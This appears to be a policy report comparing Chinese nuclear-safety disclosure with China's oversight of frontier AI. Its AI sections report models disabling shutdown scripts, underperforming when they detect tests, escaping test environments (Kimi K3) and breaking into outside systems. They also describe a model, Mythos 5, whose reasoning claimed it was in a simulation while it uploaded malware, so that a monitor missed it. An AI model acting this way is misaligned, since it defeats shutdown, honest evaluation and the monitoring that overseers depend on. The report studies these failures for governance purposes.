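The NNSA is easier to defend on the grounds that national practices differ. Sfen notes that thresholds vary by country and reactor type, and it places the Chinese values within the range of international averages. EDF made much the same point in the statement that said it would have shut the reactor down. This is fairly strong evidence that the new limit was not reckless, because EDF was criticising the decision to keep running and would have strengthened its case by criticising the limit too.

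However, national practice doesn't explain the timing. By Framatome's account, the NNSA started with the French value and abandoned it only after the fuel began to leak. A regulator licensing the world's first EPR might reasonably borrow the designer's figure and have no reason to study it closely until a reactor came near it. But operators usually ask for a higher limit only when they need one, which is also when a regulator is under the most pressure to agree, and the NNSA had few of the legal protections that would help it refuse.

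Outside pressure probably affected CGN more than the NNSA. CGN stopped the reactor six weeks after the leak to CNN and eight days after its French partner, EDF, publicly disagreed with it, while insisting that no rule required it to stop. The timing suggests that pressure played a part, but the worsening readings could have led CGN to the same decision. EDF's analysis may also have persuaded CGN's engineers on technical grounds, which is one benefit of an experienced foreign partner. There is no sign that the NNSA reconsidered the higher limit.

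The NNSA most likely approved a limit that was acceptable by international standards, at the request of an operator that wanted to avoid an early shutdown. The decision doesn't appear to have endangered the public, but it was probably a mistake, because the damage was spreading and the later inspection found far more leaking fuel than the five rods the NNSA had estimated. It is not known whether the NNSA properly reviewed the request or approved it simply to oblige CGN.

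The NNSA's file on the revised specification would answer most of that question. It should contain CGN's application, the technical review and the dated approval. New accident calculations and strict conditions on further operation would support the NNSA, while a thin review, or an application that relied on the need for electricity, would support its critics. Comparing the file's dates with the plant's log of gas in the cooling water would show whether the NNSA approved the higher limit only after the reactor had exceeded the old one.

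## How has news of other nuclear problems in China come out?

News of the Taishan fuel damage came out in a fairly typical way. Outsiders were also first to reveal several earlier problems at Chinese plants, including a very similar fuel leak at Daya Bay in 2010. The NNSA publishes a good deal, sometimes including misconduct at state companies, but often long after the event. Hong Kong's government now passes on news of minor events within a day or two, but the city's investigative journalism has become much weaker.

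### Six cases

| Problem | Happened or discovered | Became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinshan 1: broken structures below the core | July 1998 | By early July 1999 | Unclear; Japanese media reported it and Chinese officials confirmed it |
| Daya Bay 2: leaking fuel rod | 23 May 2010 | 14–15 June 2010 | Radio Free Asia, then a Hong Kong part-owner |
| Yangjiang: concealed pump failure | March 2015 | May or August 2016 | Environment ministry |
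| Taishan 1: excess carbon in the reactor vessel | Known at the French EPR by April 2015 | 2016 | FactWire |
| Taishan 1: cracked deaerator | During tests, by 2017 | 2017 | FactWire |
| Taishan 1: damaged fuel | Suspected from October 2020 | 14 June 2021 | CNN, from a leaked memo |

The list includes only problems that somebody revealed, so it can't show how many stayed secret. Five of the six cases happened in Guangdong, next to Hong Kong, although about three-quarters of China's reactors are elsewhere. Guangdong's plants have had more foreign partners and more reporters nearby, so they are not necessarily worse than the others.

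### Qinshan, 1998

Qinshan 1 was the first reactor China designed itself. In its 1997–98 cycle, staff had trouble pushing some measuring instruments into the core, so they inspected the structures beneath it during the refuelling outage of July 1998. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the force of the water flow had damaged 23 of the 33 columns that guided the instruments, and loose parts had worn the lining at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The magazine did not mention any damage to the fuel.

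The operator asked foreign experts for advice that October and then invited bids for the repair. Westinghouse won the contract, turned the damaged assembly upside down to reach the broken parts, and finished work at the site on 17 June 1999. Several foreign companies therefore probably knew about the damage months before the Chinese public did.

The news came out about a year after the discovery. India Environment Portal's *Alarm at delay in reactor report* (1999) describes alarm in the Japanese media, where the Asahi Shimbun wrote of "problems in technical standards and disclosure of information". Chinese officials then confirmed that the plant had shut down because of structural flaws, according to the portal's *China closed nuclear plant quietly in '98* (1999). It is not clear who told the Japanese press.

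### Daya Bay, 2010

The Daya Bay leak is the closest precedent for Taishan. On 23 May 2010, staff noticed a slight rise in radioactive iodine and noble gas in unit 2's cooling water and concluded that one fuel rod was leaking. The reactor kept running. CLP, a Hong Kong electricity company that owns a quarter of the plant, said nothing publicly for three weeks.

On 14 June the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia asked the Hong Kong government about the leak. Officials then had to ask CLP what had happened, according to *Security Bureau's response to Guangdong Nuclear Power Station incident* (2010). CLP confirmed the leak the next day. Chinese state media did not mention it, according to Eco-Business's *Chinese Nuclear Plant Experienced a Small Leak Last Month, a Stakeholder Says*.

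Nobody had broken the notification rules. CLP's nuclear subsidiary, HKNIC, told the government that the leak was too minor even for level 0 on the INES scale, so it did not have to be reported. Hong Kong gave roughly the same explanation in 2021 for why it had not heard about the damaged fuel at Taishan.

Two government officials already sat on HKNIC's board and received monthly reports of events at the plant, but only those at level 0 or above. Hong Kong's own warning systems would not have detected a leaking fuel rod in a reactor that kept running either. According to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *LCQ1*, an answer to a legislator's question, the city monitored radiation in the air and in drinking water from Guangdong. CLP would also notice at once if the plant's electricity supply stopped.

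Hong Kong legislators criticised the plant's operators, and the disclosure rules changed within eight months. HKNIC had previously posted a monthly count of level 0 events and summarised only level 1 events. From January 2011 it announced every non-emergency event at level 0 or above within two working days, with a summary and a preliminary rating (Dalton, 2011, *China's Guangdong Plant Boosts Operational Transparency*; presentation to Hong Kong legislators, January 2011).

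That presentation, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Presentation to Panel on Security* (2011), compares the new rule with practice abroad. Britain's regulator and a large Canadian operator published events quarterly, and two Japanese operators did so monthly. France's regulator published all events at level 1 and above but only some at level 0, with delays ranging from a few days to 45 days. Daya Bay's new rule called for faster publication than any of these.

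But under the new rule, another small fuel leak like the one that had caused the trouble could still have stayed private. HKNIC would publish events below level 0 only "where necessary" if they might worry the public, and its examples were a minor earthquake, a typhoon or a fire near the plant. The same gap in disclosure appeared on a larger scale a decade later at Taishan, which has no Hong Kong shareholder.

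### Yangjiang, 2015

In March 2015 a pump failed at the Yangjiang plant, and four operators who had broken the rules hid their mistakes by leaving them out of the records. According to Chen's *Technician shortage in China 'threatens nuclear plant safety'*, CGN said it had not known about the failure until February 2016, when a "self-inspection, self-correction campaign" uncovered it. The ministry revoked the team leader's senior operator's licence and gave the other three warnings.

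Chen dates the ministry's announcement to May 2016, while Ng, in *China's nuclear error and cover-up unlikely to hurt reactor exports, industry competitiveness*, dates it to 5 August. The ministry may have decided the penalties in May and published them in August. The public found out 14 to 17 months after the failure, depending on which date is right.

The Yangjiang operators hid the pump failure during a National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) campaign against concealment. According to the NNSA's annual report for 2014, *国家核安全局2014年报*, the campaign promised "zero tolerance" of concealment, false reporting and rule-breaking, and was meant to reach every licence holder and all key staff. It ran from August 2014 to August 2015.

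Still, the case counts in the Chinese system's favour. The company looked for hidden problems and found one, and the ministry punished those responsible and announced it. The announcement also served the industry, because China wanted to export reactors. George Borovas, a lawyer who advises on nuclear projects, told Ng that an industry's reputation depends partly on how openly the regulator and operator respond to an incident. The discovery took eleven months, however, which is less reassuring. The punishment also fell on four individuals, although the team that hid the pump failure may have been following the example of others.

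### Hong Kong reporters and Taishan

FactWire, a non-profit news agency crowdfunded by Hong Kong readers, reported two faults at Taishan before the reactor started. The first, in 2016, was excess carbon in the steel of the reactor vessel. The French regulator had announced the same flaw at Flamanville 3, Taishan's sister plant, in April 2015, so FactWire was following up a known problem. The second, a cracked deaerator, was more clearly FactWire's own discovery, because CGN admitted a defect only after FactWire reported it.

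FactWire also showed that reporters can find problems in public records, without a leak. Its findings on Taishan 1's outages from human error came from comparing reactors in data that China itself had submitted to the IAEA.

### What the law requires

The Nuclear Safety Law came into force in 2018, after every case in the table except the 2021 fuel damage. Its chapter on disclosure is fairly broad. Article 63 requires the NNSA to publish its licensing decisions, inspection reports, the overall state of nuclear safety, environmental radiation levels and information about accidents. Article 64 requires operators to publish their safety rules, the safety status of their plants, an annual safety report and monitoring data on their discharges. Article 65 requires publication "in a timely manner" and lets anyone apply for nuclear safety information. Officials who fail to disclose required information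 can face disciplinary action under Article 75.

The law allows operators and the NNSA to disclose little. It does not define "safety status", so an operator could argue that a reactor with leaking fuel is safe as long as it stays within its limits. Article 64 lets the NNSA decide the details of operators' disclosures. Article 69 refers to separate rules on state and trade secrets, and the NNSA or CGN could try to use these to withhold Taishan's gas limit, although neither is known to have done so.

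Under Article 60, the authority in charge of the nuclear industry or the provincial government, not the NNSA, releases information about the emergency response to a serious accident. Both may have more to lose from bad news than the NNSA does.

In Article 68, the National People's Congress gave everyone the right to report hazards and violations to the authorities. But the article does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and its next paragraph forbids people to invent or spread false information about nuclear safety. The police can punish those who do. In theory, a worker who is sure of the facts has little to fear from that ban, but early warnings often come from people who suspect a problem and can't prove it, and they might reasonably stay quiet.

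### What the NNSA publishes

The NNSA's website and annual reports contain more criticism than one might expect. The ministry has named companies it punished. According to Reuters, it announced on its website that it had fined Dalian Teikoku Canned Motor Pump, a Japanese-owned supplier, for breaking welding rules at Yangjiang and failing to register the design of a pump for Hongyanhe.

The annual report for 2017, on the Chinese government's website gov.cn (2019), states that no facility had an event at INES level 2 or above that year. It has 32 pages on nuclear power plants, 16 on safety equipment, and only four on monitoring radiation in the environment.

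Published information about nuclear problems can go unnoticed for years. In April 2026, Kyodo News was still reporting on steam generator tubes that had leaked in 2011. The NNSA had recorded the facts in Chinese, among many others, but the foreign press took years to collect them. A searchable database of events would make such delays less likely.

### The missing emission data

Kyodo also reported in 2026 that detailed figures for radioactive emissions from Chinese plants had stopped appearing. Neither the original report nor a Chinese reply had been found by early December, so the claim remains unconfirmed. IANS has relayed a wider accusation that Chinese officials hide nuclear information, but its article is polemical and second-hand, so it is weak evidence.

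Figures for individual plants existed a few years ago. A comparison by Japan's embassy in China lists Qinshan's 2021 releases of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, as 218 trillion becquerels in liquid waste and 114 trillion into the air.

Such numbers became politically awkward in 2023, when China was criticizing Japan's plan to release treated water from Fukushima. Taiwan News reported that, according to a Japanese government document, Chinese plants had released water with up to 6.5 times as much tritium as Japan intended to release. *Japan claim on Chinese nuclear plant waste dismissed* (Hou, 2023) reports that the NNSA rejected the comparison that July.

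Qinshan's tritium figure for 2021 was about ten times Japan's planned annual maximum of 22 trillion becquerels, but it was not unusual for a plant of its kind. Two of Qinshan's reactors use heavy water, which produces far more tritium than ordinary water. The embassy's list gives 480 trillion becquerels for liquid releases from Canada's Pickering reactors, which also use heavy water, and 323 trillion for Heysham 2 in Britain. China could have answered the criticism by publishing more data with an explanation. If it withdrew the data instead, the 2023 dispute is a plausible reason, but there is no direct evidence of this.

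The loss would matter for more than tritium. When fuel rods leak, a plant usually releases more noble gas through its chimney, so monthly figures for each reactor could let outsiders spot fuel damage without a leaked memo. This is partly why the French group CRIIRAD asked for Taishan's. An annual total for a whole plant would hide most of that signal. Article 64 still requires operators to publish discharge data but does not itself specify how detailed the data must be.

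### Hong Kong's official channel and its press

Official news of events at the Yangjiang nuclear plant now reaches Hong Kong quickly. In March 2018 the city's government learned of an event from the operator's website and announced it one day after it happened, according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Operational event at Yangjiang Nuclear Power Station*. When a water pump at Yangjiang 1 stopped on 15 October 2025 and a backup started, Guangdong's nuclear emergency office told the Security Bureau the next day. News of the January 2026 event at Yangjiang 3 also took one day, according to *Yangjiang power plant event reported*.

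HKNIC gives the deadline for reporting an event at Daya Bay as two working days or 72 hours after staff confirm it, rather than after it happens. This reporting channel works well for minor events that the operator has already classified, but it depends on that classification. Hong Kong heard nothing through it about the fuel damage at Taishan.

The unofficial channels have become much weaker. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. Apple Daily, the city's largest pro-democracy newspaper, closed in June 2021, ten days after the news about Taishan broke, because the police had arrested its executives and the authorities had frozen its assets. Stand News closed that December after a police raid, and Citizen News followed within days. FactWire shut down in June 2022. Between 2021 and 2022, Hong Kong fell from 80th to 148th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom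 ranking.

Radio Free Asia, which had broken the Daya Bay story, closed its Hong Kong office in March 2024, citing concern for its staff under the city's new security law. The law covers state secrets, including some scientific and technological information. The broadcaster suspended its news operation in October 2025 after losing American funding, and resumed some broadcasts to China in early 2026.

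In 2021 Beijing also rewrote the election rules for Hong Kong's legislature so that only candidates it considers patriots can stand. This removed most of the politicians likely to press CLP or the government as legislators did in 2010.

Some independent journalism survives. Hong Kong Free Press covered the French criticism of Taishan in 2021, and the South China Morning Post reported the Yangjiang concealment in detail. Foreign news agencies can also read NNSA documents from abroad, as Kyodo did. But reporters who rely on these documents from abroad are unlikely to meet the engineers who saw a problem first-hand.

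### A Japanese comparison

Nuclear companies hide things in other countries too. Japan has a free press and a regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, that the government made independent after Fukushima. Yet in January 2026 Chubu Electric, the owner of the Hamaoka plant, admitted that its staff might have manipulated the earthquake data in its application to restart two reactors.

Engineers estimate how hard an earthquake would shake the site by simulating it repeatedly with small random differences. Chubu had told the regulator that it produced 20 simulated waves and chose the one closest to the average as representative. The company has said that staff instead produced many sets of 20 and chose among the results. From about 2018, they also picked the wave they wanted first and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Choosing waves in these ways could understate the expected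 shaking and so reduce the cost of strengthening the plant.

The regulator's experts did not notice, and in 2023 they broadly accepted Chubu's estimate of the shaking. A whistleblower alerted the regulator in February 2025. The public found out eleven months later, about eight years after staff began choosing the waves in this way.

An older Japanese case stayed hidden for about as long. On 18 June 1999, an unplanned chain reaction lasted 15 minutes at Shika 1 during an inspection. According to World Nuclear News, it came to light only after the authorities ordered power companies in November 2006 to check their records. Nobody was hurt, but the event received a provisional rating of level 2, higher than any publicly known event at a Chinese power reactor.

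Both Japanese cases stayed secret much longer than the pump failure at Yangjiang, which shows that elections and a free press are not enough to make operators honest. We can't conclude that Japanese companies are more secretive than Chinese ones, because the longest Chinese concealments may still be hidden. Company records and employees' consciences matter in both countries.

The cases differ more clearly in what happened afterwards. Japan's regulator stopped its review of the Hamaoka reactors and discussed the case in public, and Chubu's president apologised at a press conference. The NNSA has still not published the old and new gas limits for Taishan. The Chubu whistleblower also went to the national regulator, while the one who described Taishan's broken springs went public through CRIIRAD, in France. One person's choice proves little, but people in the industry will report more problems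 to a regulator they trust.

### What each source tends to reveal

Foreign partners are best at explaining technical causes, usually when they have their own reason to speak. EDF and the French authorities explained Taishan's broken springs because France was about to start a reactor of the same design. Partners are less reliable at giving the first warning. CLP waited three weeks in 2010, and EDF waited about eight months in 2020–21. Their role will shrink because most of the reactors China is now building are Chinese designs without a foreign shareholder.

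Reporters tend to reveal problems below the official threshold, which nobody is required to disclose. They can also force a company to confirm what it already knows, as Radio Free Asia did with CLP and FactWire did with CGN. But they need sources inside the industry or usable public data, and both are probably harder to find from Hong Kong than they were in 2017.

The NNSA is most open about minor events and about faults it can blame on a company or its workers, especially once they are fixed. It is much less open about its own judgement. It is not known to have volunteered the reasoning behind a disputed decision to let a reactor keep running in any of the six cases.

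## Who oversees frontier AI in China today?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the main overseer of AI in China. It can block a chatbot's release to the Chinese public until the developer passes a security assessment, but the assessment mostly covers politically sensitive and other prohibited content. China has no comprehensive AI law or separate AI agency, and it does not require a licence to train a model. Its most detailed official document on severe risks, such as AI escaping human control, is not binding. There is no well-known case of a Chinese authority stopping a frontier model because people could misuse it or because it could cause harm on its own.

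### The bodies that share the work

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the office of the Communist Party's top commission on cyberspace, which gives it more political weight than its title suggests. It first became known for controlling online content and later took on data protection and network security.

Several ministries also have a role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after the AI industry and many of its technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, promotes AI and is helping to plan a future AI law. The science ministry has rules on research ethics, the police deal with cybercrime, and the commerce ministry controls technology exports. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according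 to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The China AI Safety and Development Association started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is sometimes described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It represents Chinese experts abroad, and some of its members test models, but it has no power to license, inspect or stop anything.

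### How a developer files a chatbot

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures that the CAC issued with six other government bodies. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

The developer first tests its own model. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials access to the model so they can ask it their own questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it forwards the application to CAC headquarters, which reviews it again before issuing a filing number. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed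 model can use a simpler provincial registration.

Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the developer has to wait for the number before launching. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, 302 by the end of 2024, but not of those it has refused. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. So the CAC does turn models away, at least temporarily, but outsiders can't count how many or compare the reasons.

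### What the assessment measures

TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance on AI safety, published the technical requirements in February 2024. A national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

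Assessors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permissible questions, some about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject.

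These pass marks are reasonable for offensive or unlawful text, where an occasional bad answer does limited damage. They would be far too loose for biological weapons, since one good set of instructions could be enough. Asking a chatbot questions also reveals little about how the same model behaves when it works for hours as an agent with access to software tools.

The 2024 text does mention such dangers. It tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

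### Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons

TC260 deals with severe risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, and has released a new version each September since 2024. In the first version, TC260 said future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles than a working guide.

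Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the change in the risks covered a significant evolution and noted the Party's "unwavering focus" on content.

Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version no longer presents loss of control as only a future scenario. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into outside systems. It concludes that such behaviour also makes safety tests less reliable. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and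 that people may not be able to predict or control how fast it advances.

TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks by people using AI from attacks that an AI carries out without being told to. AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. An agent with a legitimate task might also break into a system because that helps it finish. The framework is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, while users of an open model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy.

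None of this obliges a company to do anything. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is guidance but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That could give it some force, because a developer who needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow its advice. Outsiders can't easily tell which parts officials insist on.

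Specialists at the CAC acknowledge that testing is behind. Wang Zhiwei, of its data and technology support centre, said that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails was urgently needed, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the intended system would combine self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, as The Straits Times notes, but do not require them to.

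Work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models began in July 2026. According to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. These are much more ordinary problems than an AI that resists shutdown.

The emphasis may be deliberate. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked governance measures by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that it gave loss of control over very advanced AI "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank still called for long-term monitoring. Its ranking is open to challenge now that TC260 itself cites models escaping from test environments.

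### Which rules are binding

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 now commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is the highest-ranking legal text on AI safety in China, but it places no specific duty on developers and names no agency to do the monitoring. The amendments also raised fines for serious breaches of network security, which could affect an AI company with poorly protected systems.

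On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of governance, after several years of rules about filing, content and data. The guidelines call for developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision to the user. The guidelines are more practical than the framework, but such guidelines set policy and do not normally carry penalties.

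| Document | Date | Main subject | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Content, data and filing | Yes |
| Research ethics review measures | December 2023 | Ethics of sensitive research | Yes, where they apply |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content | Yes |
| Generative AI security standard | November 2025 | Content and training data | Voluntary in form, but the basis for filing |
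| Cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Reporting damage to networks and data | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | State support and supervision of AI | No specific duties |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Agents, including loss of control | Policy guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | All risks, including loss of control and cyberattack | No |

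Developers can also be sued for damages. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI and civil liability, covering deepfakes, voice cloning and hallucinations, according to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026). The guidance applies existing law to harm that has already happened, so it is of limited use against a catastrophe.

### What developers publish

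The most detailed Chinese tests for dangerous capabilities come from a state-backed laboratory rather than the leading companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that some models crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one. Those results are well out of date because models have improved so much since.

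Chinese AI companies have promised more on safety than they have publicly shown. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and be more open about risks. DeepSeek published safety comparisons with its R1 model in 2025, but these mostly covered harmful answers and attempts to trick the model into giving them. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai grades in the D range for their safety practices. Several American companies also did badly, and none got better than a C+.

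There are signs of more concern in 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might have to speed up to "feel the risks".

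A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests that they need not wait. The model got around the restrictions of a test environment in August 2026. The warning came from foreign testers, though accounts differ on which ones. The Straits Times says the environment belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American firm.

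### Reporting incidents

No Chinese rule specifically requires a developer to report that a model has shown a dangerous capability. The closest are general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. An AI agent that damaged a Chinese hospital's computers could easily fall under these rules. A model that tried to escape during an internal test, or gave useful advice on making a pathogen, would probably not, because it would not have harmed a network or its data.

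The 2023 measures on generative AI add a narrower duty, which again concerns what reaches users. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

At their summit in September 2026, China and the United States announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for exchanging information about some incidents, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The channel links governments, so Beijing could pass on only what Chinese companies had told it or what it had found out itself. Thorbecke also points out that China declined a call on an existing military crisis line during the 2023 dispute over its balloon.

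### Can anyone stop a model?

The Cyberspace Administration of China can stop a public release in China by withholding a filing number. Once a service is running, the agency can order corrections, and it can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Local offices have done this on a small scale. In 2024, an office in Chongqing suspended a website's AI writing function for 15 days over illegal content.

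Recent enforcement has similar aims. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the increase in enforcement in 2026 mainly to the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the CAC penalised Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, so the CAC is willing to punish a very large company. It has also reportedly been investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's leading developers. But *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says that case is about data that may have reached the American company Anthropic, not the safety of the developers' models.

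The CAC does not publish refusals, so it may have quietly held back a model because of its hacking or biological capabilities. The published pass marks would not have required it to do so.

Officials have less control over open models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Publishing a file is not obviously a "service to the public" under the 2023 measures. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A social media account linked to state television then announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps without this registration. The process gives officials a chance to object before a model permanently leaves the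 country, but it is a trade control, and there is no public evidence that it includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

Training is the largest gap in oversight. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing it. The science ministry's ethics rules are the closest thing to a check on training. Since December 2023, research institutions and companies have had to submit certain projects to an ethics committee, and some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The projects that need this second review include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger safety or health. A committee can refuse approval, but the developer normally appoints it, and the rules set no limits on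 dangerous capabilities.

China's leaders could order a halt to any project in the country, whatever the regulations say. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". To act on that principle while a model was still in training, officials would first have to learn that something was wrong, and the developer has no clear duty to tell them.

### The law still to come

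China had no dedicated national AI law in November 2026, but the National Development and Reform Commission said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had reported the same plan in July, and a foreign ministry official repeated it at the United Nations in August.

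There is some reason to doubt the speed. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. Meanwhile, the government has preferred narrower rules and standards, which it can revise every year. This helps in a field that changes so fast, and the three versions of the safety framework kept up with new risks fairly well. But a law could create a duty to report dangerous test results and give inspectors the right to enter laboratories, which a standards committee can't do.

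The legislature has moved faster on an international body. On 6 November 2026 it ratified the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). TC260 describes the organisation as a platform for coordinating countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, a role that would not include inspecting Chinese laboratories.

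## What does the nuclear record suggest about Chinese oversight of frontier AI?

The nuclear record suggests that China can regulate a hazardous technology competently when it has detailed rules to follow and its leaders fear an accident. It also suggests that the public would often learn of a problem from outsiders before the regulator announced it. Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that helped the NNSA, so the NNSA's fairly good safety record is only mildly reassuring. The weakness in disclosure probably carries over to AI, although American developers have a similar one.

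### Seven conditions compared

The last column shows whether each difference makes the nuclear precedent more or less reassuring for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear power in China | Frontier AI in China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signal | Regular gas readings from the cooling water | Occasional tests, which a model may recognise | Less reassuring |
| International standards | Detailed IAEA standards | None of similar detail | Less reassuring |
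| Past disasters | Chernobyl and Fukushima | None comparable | Less reassuring |
| Developers | A few state-owned groups | More numerous, mostly private | Mixed |
| Pace | About six years to build a reactor | New models every few months | Less reassuring |
| Technical body | A support centre with 558 posts | Capable laboratories without regulatory powers | Less reassuring |
| Foreign partners | EDF and Framatome at Taishan | No close equivalent, but many published models | Mixed |

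The warning signal matters most, because a regulator can't act on a danger that nobody has noticed. A cracked fuel rod releases xenon even if nobody is checking for damage, and staff know to stop the reactor when the xenon exceeds a numerical limit. The signal is still imperfect, since the NNSA probably greatly underestimated the damage at Taishan.

AI developers rely heavily on pre-release tests, but some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company's pre-release checks had not shown that the models might behave so badly.

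Logs of what a model does are the closest thing AI has to a coolant sample. Anthropic scanned about 481 million of them, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. Xenon readings and logs both need interpreting, but logs can also contain the model's own misleading explanation of what it is doing. In the worst incident, a model called Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic later tested one type of monitoring program on that log, and the program missed the attack because the model's written reasoning made it look harmless.

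The NNSA could copy international standards. Chinese officials have no equally detailed text on frontier AI, so they must write their own tests for dangerous capabilities or do without. The standards committee TC260 has moved faster than the NNSA, issuing a new safety framework every September, while the NNSA took until 2021 to draft a replacement for its 2004 operating code. But TC260's frameworks are not binding, which makes them easier to produce quickly.

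Fear of an accident also helped the NNSA, which gained staff and money after Fukushima. AI has had no disaster on that scale, so its regulators lack the same political support and may get it only after one happens.

The pace of AI makes this worse. By the time its assessment of Mythos 5 was published, Anthropic already had two newer models to compare it with. A regulator that took a year to review each model would mostly be reviewing old ones. However, a company can switch off a model on its own servers almost at once, while a reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown. Switching the model off doesn't help if the company has published it for download or if the model has copied itself elsewhere.

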